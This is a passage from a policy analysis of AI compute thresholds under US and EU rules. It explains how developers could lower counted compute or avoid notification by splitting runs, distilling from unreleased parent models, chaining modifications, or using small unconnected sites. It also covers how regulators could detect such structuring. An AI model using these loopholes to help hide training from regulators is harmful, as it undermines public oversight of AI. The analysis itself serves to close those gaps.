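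A new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

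Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bits doubles the speed. Using TPP therefore largely removes the uncertainty over number formats that affected the 2023 order. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is less than a hundredth of the order's cluster threshold.

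The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting a run among a provider's linked sites therefore does not avoid the limit. A Chinese customer could still rent from unconnected data centers that each stay under the limit. The four-site run would take about 21 years at one such data center, so the customer would need more than 200 of them to finish it in 36 days.

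Congress is considering two bills that would go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would give BIS explicit power to license remote access itself, and in July it was awaiting a vote in the Senate. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

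A Japanese company could therefore rent all 160,000 chips for the four-site run from American providers, at one site or several, and the providers apparently would not have to report the run to the federal government.

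## Splits that lower a model's counted compute

A model-based threshold counts compute from every site, but only compute used for the model in question. A developer may therefore be able to lower the count by dividing the work between two models or two companies, depending on how each rule defines a single model and determines whose model it is.

### Two runs, one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and some months later trains the same weights further with another 5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the American threshold, though neither run reaches it alone.

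The 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold applied to the model, so the natural reading adds the two runs together. But the order had no rule about later training, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) finds it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. A developer could have described the second run as fine-tuning of a finished model. That argument is weak when the second run is nearly as big as the first, but nothing in the order ruled it out.

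The wording of BIS's 2024 proposal, also in the Federal Register, is harder to apply. It required a report from anyone conducting "any AI model training run using" more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, the developer has conducted two runs and need not report either. However, BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave pre-training and fine-tuning techniques as examples. A process can have several stages, so the two runs might count as one, but the definition fits each run separately just as well. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because BIS could easily have written "model" instead of "run", as the order did.

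BIS also didn't define when a run ends. A restart after a hardware failure wouldn't normally count as a new run, but it's much less clear whether training on different data after a planned four-month break would.

Each of the two runs exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by itself. If they were ten times smaller, at 6 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both would still count towards the threshold, because it applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider would have to notify the European Commission.

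The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that a company's changes to its own model would create a distinct model if they took more than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second run would have passed that threshold, but the final guidelines dropped the proposal and treat later work by the same provider as part of the same model. Even if there were two models, the compute count would be the same, because a provider has to include the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on.

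The result changes again if a second, unrelated company does the second run:

| Second run | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | EU AI Act (both runs ten times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, same weights | Probably reportable | Unclear, perhaps not | Notifiable |
| Unrelated company, same weights | Probably reportable by the second company | Not reportable | Notifiable by the second company |
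| Same company, starting from random weights | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not notifiable |

In the second row, the order's phrase "was trained using" helps the regulator because it doesn't specify who did the training. The proposal's word "conducting" hinders the regulator because neither company conducted all of the training, even if the two runs are one process.

Pistillo and Villalobos read California's vetoed SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning compute only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, if a developer split training into two runs and kept the first below the threshold, the second run's compute would not have counted.

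For the United States, they recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in a single round or in total. They chose 15% because about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. They prefer this rule to the EU's "cumulative" count because most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, and counting all of it would be a nuisance for little gain. The second run in the example uses 83% as much compute as the first, so it would count. The rule would still leave a small gap, because a developer could pre-train with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tune with 1.4 × 10²⁵ and remain below the limit on paper.

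### Merged and averaged weights

Developers sometimes train several models separately and then combine their parameters into one model, for example by averaging them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider has to count the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merged model. If four models are trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and then merged, the counted compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

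The same reasoning applies when sites train copies of a model and average them every hundred steps or so, as in DiLoCo. Each site's compute counts toward the model's total, however rarely the sites exchange updates.

How often sites averaged their copies of the model might have mattered under the 2024 US proposal. Sites that average their copies thousands of times are plainly conducting one run. But if four sites each used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and averaged their copies only once, at the end, a developer could have argued that it had conducted four runs, each far below 10²⁶. The averaged model might well be poor, but the definition of a training run did not make clear whether BIS should count one run or four.

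The EU rule leaves open whether a base model's compute counts twice when a provider merges two variants of it. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes two variants with 10²⁴ FLOP each, and averages them. Adding the full history of both variants gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider performed only 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The base should surely count once, because the Act refers to the amount of computation used and the provider trained the base only once.

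The same rule covers model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model's parameters as the starting point for part of a larger one. The compute for both stages counts. Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion can take 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. With a 50% reduction, a model with a count of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting both stages doesn't remove this difference, because the developer has used less compute.

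The EU guidelines have no exception for weights that anyone can download. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes excluding free public resources from the count, partly because their records are often unreliable and partly because everyone already has access to them. It would still count anything the same developer had released recently, such as within six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and then leave it out of its own total. The EU's rule for weights doesn't need that exception because it already counts public weights, but its rule for public synthetic data would benefit from one.

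### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent" or "teacher". In the EU, the student's compute count leaves out the parent's training but includes the compute used to generate private data.

Training a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Using the parent to generate 2 trillion tokens of private text, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on that text and 8 trillion tokens from other sources would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

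*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) sets out four ways to account for a teacher. Applied to this example, they give very different totals:

| Counted besides the student's own training | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the data (the EU's method) | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the parent | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Both | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The student is below 10²⁵ by the EU's method and well above it if the parent's training counts.

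Counting the generated data limits this practice somewhat. If the developer keeps only a third of the parent's output, the parent has to generate 6 trillion tokens, and the student's total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In another kind of distillation, the parent processes the student's training text and supplies its own probabilities for every next token. This would take 10²⁵ FLOP for all 10 trillion tokens. The guidelines don't mention this method, but the compute clearly contributes to the student's capabilities, so it should count under the general rule.

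Casper and colleagues call the exclusion of a teacher model's training the "distillation loophole" and consider closing it essential. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which owes part of its ability to another DeepSeek model, R1. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 leaves out R1's training. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, so the Commission appears to have changed its position in the final text.

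The Commission did not explain the exclusion, but there are decent reasons for it. If a company distils one parent into ten students, adding the parent's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each would count the same work ten times. A developer that learns from another company's model may not know how much compute its training took. *Distillation Scaling Laws* considers it appropriate to leave out the teacher's training when the teacher already exists or has another use, such as serving customers. In the EU, a parent that serves customers is on the market, so its provider should have notified the Commission of it separately.

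### An unreleased parent

These reasons are much weaker when a developer trains a parent model only to make a student and never releases the parent. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a parent an "incognito" model. It is uncertain whether its developer has to notify the Commission.

The case against a duty is that the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and writing training data for another model looks like development.

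However, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product for others. Using a parent model to train a student could meet this test, because the student is a product that would not exist in its present form without the parent. But that argument would also cover nearly every research model, leaving little of the exclusion for development. It is more convincing if the parent keeps producing data for regular updates to a student that is already on sale. If the developer started training the parent with plans to release it, the Commission would expect a notification in any case.

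A second argument is that the parent and the student are the same model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, so the Commission reads "model" broadly, to include everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article, similarly concludes that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger model they came from met the lower test for that category.

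If that carries over to the 10²⁵ threshold, releasing the student means releasing a version of a model with systemic risk. But the annex on counting excludes a parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Because this exclusion is the more specific rule, it probably prevails when a provider adds up its compute. It is less clear that the exclusion also decides whether the student and its parent are one model, and a provider would be unwise to rely on it for that without asking.

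The exclusion may also be inconsistent with Recital 111, since training a parent solely to distil it seems to be an activity meant to improve the student before deployment. The Court of Justice could reject the exclusion, at least for a parent with no other purpose.

### Modifications by another company

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change is big enough. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the earlier example, the second company used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far more than a third. It therefore becomes the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has to notify.

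Splitting a training run between two companies can leave neither with a duty to report, even when the total compute is above the threshold. Suppose the first company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company normally isn't a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute.

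The AI Office's draft would have covered this case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the draft would have treated a modifier as a provider if the original compute and the modifier's together passed the threshold. Under the final text, a chain of companies could raise the total further. If three companies in turn each added just under a third of the compute already used, a model that started at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

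The gap is narrower than the arithmetic implies. The one-third threshold is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The companies must also be acting independently, because if one modifies a model on the original provider's behalf, the work is attributed to the original provider. Casper and colleagues would similarly treat companies in a partnership as one developer, though they acknowledge that this depends on a formal agreement.

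The one-third test is generous to companies that modify very large models. A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify that model than the EU threshold for a whole new one and still not count as the modified model's provider. The draft had a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model has more parameters, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It also wanted to keep most companies that adapt models from counting as providers, and its *General FAQ* presents the test as a support for innovation.

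If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. A modifier that doesn't know the original compute can therefore face a much lower limit. For the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², and the second company in the example would become a provider.

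### Consortia

Organisations can't lower a model's total compute by sharing the work. If three universities each contribute 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to one model, its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the coordinator usually has to notify, but in some cases the consortium itself does.

That works for a research partnership with a lead institution, but it is harder to apply to a loose group of volunteers, like the participants in the Covenant run, if no one is clearly in charge. The Act's definition of a provider is then the best guide, because somebody has to put the finished model on the market under a name.

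The American proposal defined "company" to include any "organized group of persons", with academic institutions as an example, so BIS had evidently considered informal groups. But only covered U.S. persons would have had to report. An American laboratory that supplied a fifth of the compute for a foreign consortium's run would have been a covered person, but it is doubtful that it would have "conducted" a run using more than 10²⁶ operations.

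### Several models in one product

A company can also train several models without combining their weights. Suppose it trains one for science, one for programming and one for conversation, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each, and writes software that sends each question to the most suitable model. The customer sees a single product, whose models took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train.

The Act distinguishes models from systems, which are models plus other components such as a user interface. The 10²⁵ threshold applies to a model, so the company has three models below it and no duty to notify. If it joined the three sets of weights into one network and added a trained layer to choose among them, the product might behave almost identically but would exceed the threshold. The guidelines count the compute used to train pre-existing weights that a provider integrates into a new model, so the total would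 be at least 1.8 × 10²⁵.

Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all the compute a developer uses "upstream of the final AI system". This requires much more accounting and creates some awkward cases. A small model that filters spam out of the training data would count, as would one that turns speech into text for the main model. The Commission, by contrast, excludes auxiliary models even within a single model's development.

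A system can also make up for less training by using more compute on each request, for instance by trying a problem hundreds of times and choosing the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. This extra compute does not count towards the threshold in the EU or under the American order. But the developer pays for it on every request, which makes this an expensive way to avoid a notification.

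### What a regulator can do

The European Commission can designate a powerful model for regulation even if its counted compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria include capability evaluations, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's published questions and answers. The student in the distillation example could qualify if it performed like its parent, and so could a modified model that nobody had to report to the Commission.

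Designation works less well for a group of models in one product, because the Commission designates models rather than systems. If each model is unremarkable alone, the Commission would have to argue that one of them has an equivalent impact through the system it belongs to.

The Commission also needs enough information to act. A student trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still far above the 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model, so its provider normally has to document the training process and computing resources and provide those records on request. The records may well lead the Commission to an unreleased parent. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty, but the Commission can still ask them for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal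 requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

Changing the counting rules would be more predictable for providers than designating models one by one. The list of exclusions is only in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. The tenfold reduction reflects the compute that distillation can save, which is up to about a factor of ten.

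The first is better targeted, but it works only if the regulator can learn about the teacher. The second needs no information about the teacher's training, but its tenfold reduction in the threshold assumes compute savings near the top of the range. In one cited comparison, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, which would justify a threshold only two and a half times lower. The second would also apply the same reduced threshold to a model that took a small part of its training data from another model as to one that took nearly all of it.

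In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP without changing the exclusions, a provider could train a student model with nearly ten times as much compute as it can now without having to notify the Commission, however large the unreleased parent model was.

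## Detecting a split run that nobody reports

The European Commission can apply its counting rules only to models it knows about. The EU's threshold covers the four-site run described earlier, but the Commission would normally learn of that run only if the developer estimated its own compute and reported the figure.

Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own compute figures. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm those figures, or to check that a company has disclosed every run it should have.

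A cluster is harder to hide than a training run because it needs buildings, power lines and chip deliveries. Utilities, suppliers and neighbours therefore know something about it even if its owner reports nothing.

### The argument that splitting hides runs

Splitting a run might still weaken a model-based rule indirectly. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer that wants to hide a run won't report it, so the regulator needs another way to notice it.
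2. A very large data center would alert the regulator.
3. A developer that splits a run doesn't need a very large data center.
4. Nothing else would alert the regulator.

Transformer describes a version of this worry. Governments can easily keep track of multi-gigawatt data centers today because the sites are so big. If companies stopped building them, governments might lose track of who owns which chips.

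Most of the monitoring and enforcement methods in Ansari's taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware rely on the assumption that companies train leading models in "centralised, identifiable data centres", which Ansari calls "increasingly fragile". Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps scaling up, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect large runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that developers could train models above existing compute thresholds without the large clusters that regulators expect to see.

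It is hard to dispute the premise that a regulator needs another source of information about a developer who deliberately reports nothing. The other three premises are only partly true.

### What a large site shows

A large data center shows that somebody has a lot of computing capacity, but not what they use it for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "a large leap" from finding a data center to working out how its owner uses it, and treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods.

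Power data has the same weakness. Training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, and data centers already meter their electricity use. Infrared imaging can pick up heat from undeclared sites. But Ansari notes that climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much the same. No published study has measured how often a regulator relying on power data would mistake such work for AI training.

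A regulator that spots a 300-megawatt campus therefore has good reason to question its owner, but it has not found a training run, let alone measured a model's total compute. A developer that splits a run may deprive the regulator of that lead, which is a loss, though a smaller one than losing proof would be.

### How small the sites would be

The figures given earlier for xAI's Colossus work out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, and at 40% utilisation, training on H100s would need roughly this much power:

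| Run | Chips | Total power (MW) | Power per site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, one site | 2,900 | 4 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, one site | 29,000 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, four sites | 160,000 | 240 | 60 |

A training run at the EU threshold does not need a conspicuous site, so splitting it across sites makes little difference to detection. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so over time this will be true of larger runs too.

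The very largest runs also remain conspicuous when split. In Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, the sites would average about 435 megawatts each, more than Colossus used in March 2025. Companies that split runs because they can't get enough power in one place are likely to build several enormous sites.

The argument is strongest for runs between these extremes. The four-site run replaces one 240-megawatt campus with four 60-megawatt sites. By Kryś and colleagues' conversion, each site would draw as much electricity as about 48,000 households. A utility would know about such a site, but a regulator looking only for the world's biggest data centers might overlook it.

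What the developer would have built otherwise also matters. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele point out that Europe has struggled to provide enough power at any one place. A European developer that splits a run may therefore never have been able to build a giant campus. In that case, the split gives the regulator an extra run to find but doesn't hide a large site it would otherwise have seen.

### Companies and volunteers

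Kryś and colleagues separate two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, as they use the term, one organisation coordinates work at several distant clusters. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central organisation coordinates them. One example they give of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that contributors trained on chips on different continents.

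A company running several clusters still has an address, employees and customers, and a regulator can write to it. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement that community projects invent and can also afford chips with faster memory. If they are right, a regulator that keeps in touch with a fairly short list of companies will know about most of the leading models, however many sites each company uses.

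Kryś and colleagues are more worried about community training. In a fully peer-to-peer network, new participants could join without anyone's approval, and the computers would coordinate directly with one another, so there would be no central server to find or switch off. No project had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, though some were aiming for it. Most still depended on a central server to combine updates, or on an organisation to assign and monitor the work.

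Community projects usually have to recruit in public, so a large one would be hard to keep secret. A regulator would probably have more trouble finding someone to hold responsible for the model than discovering the run. A closed group pooling its own chips would be harder to notice, but its members would need a lot of hardware to approach the compute of a leading company.

### Products, purchases and staff

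A model's release could also alert a regulator, so the weakest premise is that only a large site would. Developers generally train large models to sell or publish them. If a company released a very capable model without notifying the Commission, the Commission would have an obvious reason to ask about it. The EU rule normally applies only to models on the EU market, so the public can see most of the models it covers.

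Baker and colleagues point out that a regulator checking public products would miss models that a company uses only internally, and that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal its training history. For example, the unreleased parent model from the previous section could remain unknown to the Commission even if its student were widely sold.

Purchases also leave records. A developer needs about 160,000 H100s for the four-site run whether suppliers deliver them to one address or four. Ansari considers customs data on chips already usable for monitoring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) judge that detecting runs split across several cloud providers is probably practical. Splitting a run may even create more records, since each site needs its own permits and power supply, and the sites need links between them.

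Each site also needs staff, any of whom might report an unlawful run. Whistleblower protection needs no new technology. MIRI, an AI safety institute, calls it "a clear low-hanging fruit" in *Summary* (2026), an overview of its recent papers. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

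California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly safety staff. Each year, developers must notify employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents of their rights (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to the California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This could matter for hidden sites, because the people who install the chips or maintain the building may well be contractors.

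### What the EU can check today

The Commission's most useful power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The independent scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request.

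According to the European Commission's FAQ, the documentation has to cover energy consumption as well as computing resources. The energy figure is a useful check on split runs because energy, like compute, adds up across sites. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the four-site run would use about 210 gigawatt-hours. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, would use about 9 gigawatt-hours on the same chips. A provider that claimed the smaller run would have to understate its energy use too, and the Commission could then ask for its electricity bills.

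If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* (European Commission). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to ask for the model's parameters, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

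These powers have gaps when used to find a hidden run. The Commission has to know which model or provider to ask about, and the infrastructure that hosts a finished model may not be where the company trained it. Article 91 also covers only model providers, so the Commission cannot use it to question a utility or a landlord.

In its first requests for information, in August 2026, the AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler says the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria. A company that had wrongly left out one of its sites would therefore have had to either correct the error or repeat it in answer to a formal question.

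Staffing limits the search for unreported runs. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, so the unit had at most about one person per model, before looking for unreported ones.

### Penalties in the EU and the American states

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by giving incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

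State penalties are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's law will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's rule against false statements may not cover a false compute figure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises the rule as covering statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own safety framework. The rule also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the Assembly analysis. The state doesn't ask developers for a compute figure, so they would have little occasion to give a false one.

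Whether penalties are enough depends on what a developer gains by staying silent. Notifying the Commission costs very little, though the testing and risk management that follow cost more. A company that sells its models in Europe would risk a large fine, and possibly its access to the market, to avoid duties that its competitors also have. Most companies would probably not find that worthwhile. A government that used compute thresholds to ban training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to hide them, and fines designed for a reporting rule might not deter anyone. Fines would also do little to deter a foreign state training a model for its own use.

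### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues consider the harder case of a state that may be determined to break an international agreement. Under their scheme, organisations would declare their large clusters and what they use them for, and a verifier would check the declarations. An unreported split run could escape detection if the developer used clusters it had declared for another purpose, or chips it had never declared.

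They propose six methods, which they call layers. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential checking | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
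| Physical sensors | Sensors, such as power meters, help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Verifiers probably need separate, trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
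| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The two methods that use devices outside the chips may work on existing hardware, but all three technical methods need substantial research before a verifier can rely on them against a determined opponent. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner, though nobody knows how effective they would be.

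A verifier also can't make up for a gap in one area by being thorough in another. If it monitors every declared cluster perfectly but can't find undeclared chips, a developer will use those instead. The technical methods therefore need a way to track where chips have gone, which is the purpose of chip registries. The human methods depend less on location, since an employee can report a run at a site the verifier doesn't know about.

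### Capacity before training, or a model during it

Reports about clusters and reports about models give governments different information at different times:

| Report | When the government receives it | What it learns | What the rule doesn't expressly require |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster report | Under the 2024 proposal, up to six months before work on the cluster starts | Under the 2023 order, the cluster's existence, location and computing power | Which models the cluster will train |
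| US model report | Under the 2024 proposal, up to six months before training starts | Training plans, security measures and test results | The training sites |
| EU notification | Within two weeks of the provider knowing that the model will pass the threshold | The model's estimated compute and how the provider calculated it | The training sites |
| California release report | When the developer releases the model | Large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, among other things | The compute used |
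| New York disclosure statement | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | The company's identity and, if it is privately held, its owners | The compute used |

The two American federal reports are no longer in force. The description of New York's statement comes from Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before the governor signed the final text.

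Officials can receive a cluster report before anyone has decided what to train, which gives them time to prepare but little idea of the risk. They learn much more about the risk from a model report, but a developer can't file one until it has planned a particular model.

A government that receives both facility and model reports can check one against the other. Suppose a company reports a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If its only reported model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, officials could ask what the cluster was doing for the other five-sixths of the time. The company would have to explain, and the cluster may have been running finished models for customers.

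If the company had used the four smaller sites instead, officials applying the 2023 order would have had no capacity figure to compare with its model reports. The EU's rule doesn't provide a capacity figure either, even when a company trains everything on a single campus.

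## Thresholds that add up sites, chips or a developer's total compute

The cluster rule in the 2023 US order did not cover the four-site run because it applied its limit to each data center separately. A rule could instead apply the limit to the sites' combined total, or to all of a developer's chips, spending or training. Lawmakers in other fields have used such rules for decades, because bank customers can split cash deposits and companies can split factories to stay under a limit.

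### Cash deposits and smokestacks

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must add up the cash deposited across all its branches in one business day if it knows that the deposits are by or for the same person. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches therefore count as one of $12,000.

A customer could still use two banks, or wait until the next day. Congress therefore made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means breaking them up to avoid a report. The ban covers deposits at several banks and on several days, even if the money is legal. But prosecutors have to prove the purpose, so a shopkeeper who uses two banks for convenience commits no offence.

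A ban on structuring would work less well for compute. A developer can nearly always say that it split a run because no single site had enough electricity, and that will often be true. Rahman notes that investigators detect structured cash deposits, and suggests that officials could similarly audit organisations they suspect of hiding compute purchases. Such audits might catch a customer who rents from nine providers just to stay below each one's warning level. For most split runs, an adding-up rule is more useful because officials don't have to prove why the developer split the run.

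US air-pollution law adds together emissions from different parts of a factory. A plant generally needs a federal operating permit if, at full capacity, it could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant in a year. The US order's cluster rule similarly depended on peak speed. To stop owners from treating each smokestack as a separate plant, the rules count activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control.

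A similar test would have settled whether two halls on one campus were a single data center under the order, but it would not have helped with distant sites. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA*, that the Environmental Protection Agency could not treat a gas plant and wells up to eight miles away as adjacent just because they worked together. Distance is a sensible test for air pollution, since neighbouring plants affect the same air, but it has little to do with how capable a model is. Common control is the part of the rule worth borrowing for compute.

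### Links, workloads and owners

The four sites have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which exceeds the order's cluster limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster rule with that limit could add the sites together because fast links connect them, they train the same model, or the same company owns them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal treated machines as one cluster if they were connected by links faster than 300 Gbit/s. That threshold misses training runs split across sites that need little communication with each other, but a much lower one would count unrelated data centers as a single cluster.

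A rule based on joint workloads covers sites that train one model together over any connection. But the machines would count as a cluster only for the 36 days of the run. Their owner would have to report based on its training plans, so officials would lose the early notice that a cluster report gives them. The US export rule of November 2026 avoids some of this problem by adding together data centers that already share resources and workloads, regardless of any particular run.

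A threshold based on the chips a company owns is the easiest of these to check, because a company knows which chips it has bought. It also doesn't depend on the speed of the network links. Such a rule would permanently cover the few large cloud companies that train no models, but it would miss a developer that rents 20,000 H100s from each of eight small companies, if none of those companies owns enough chips to report. Counting rented chips too would close this gap, but would produce two reports about the same machines.

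### Registering any cluster above 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests in a draft treaty with a much stricter purpose. The MIRI team wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

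Every "covered chip cluster" would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. This means any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- Links of more than 25 Gbit/s connect them.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

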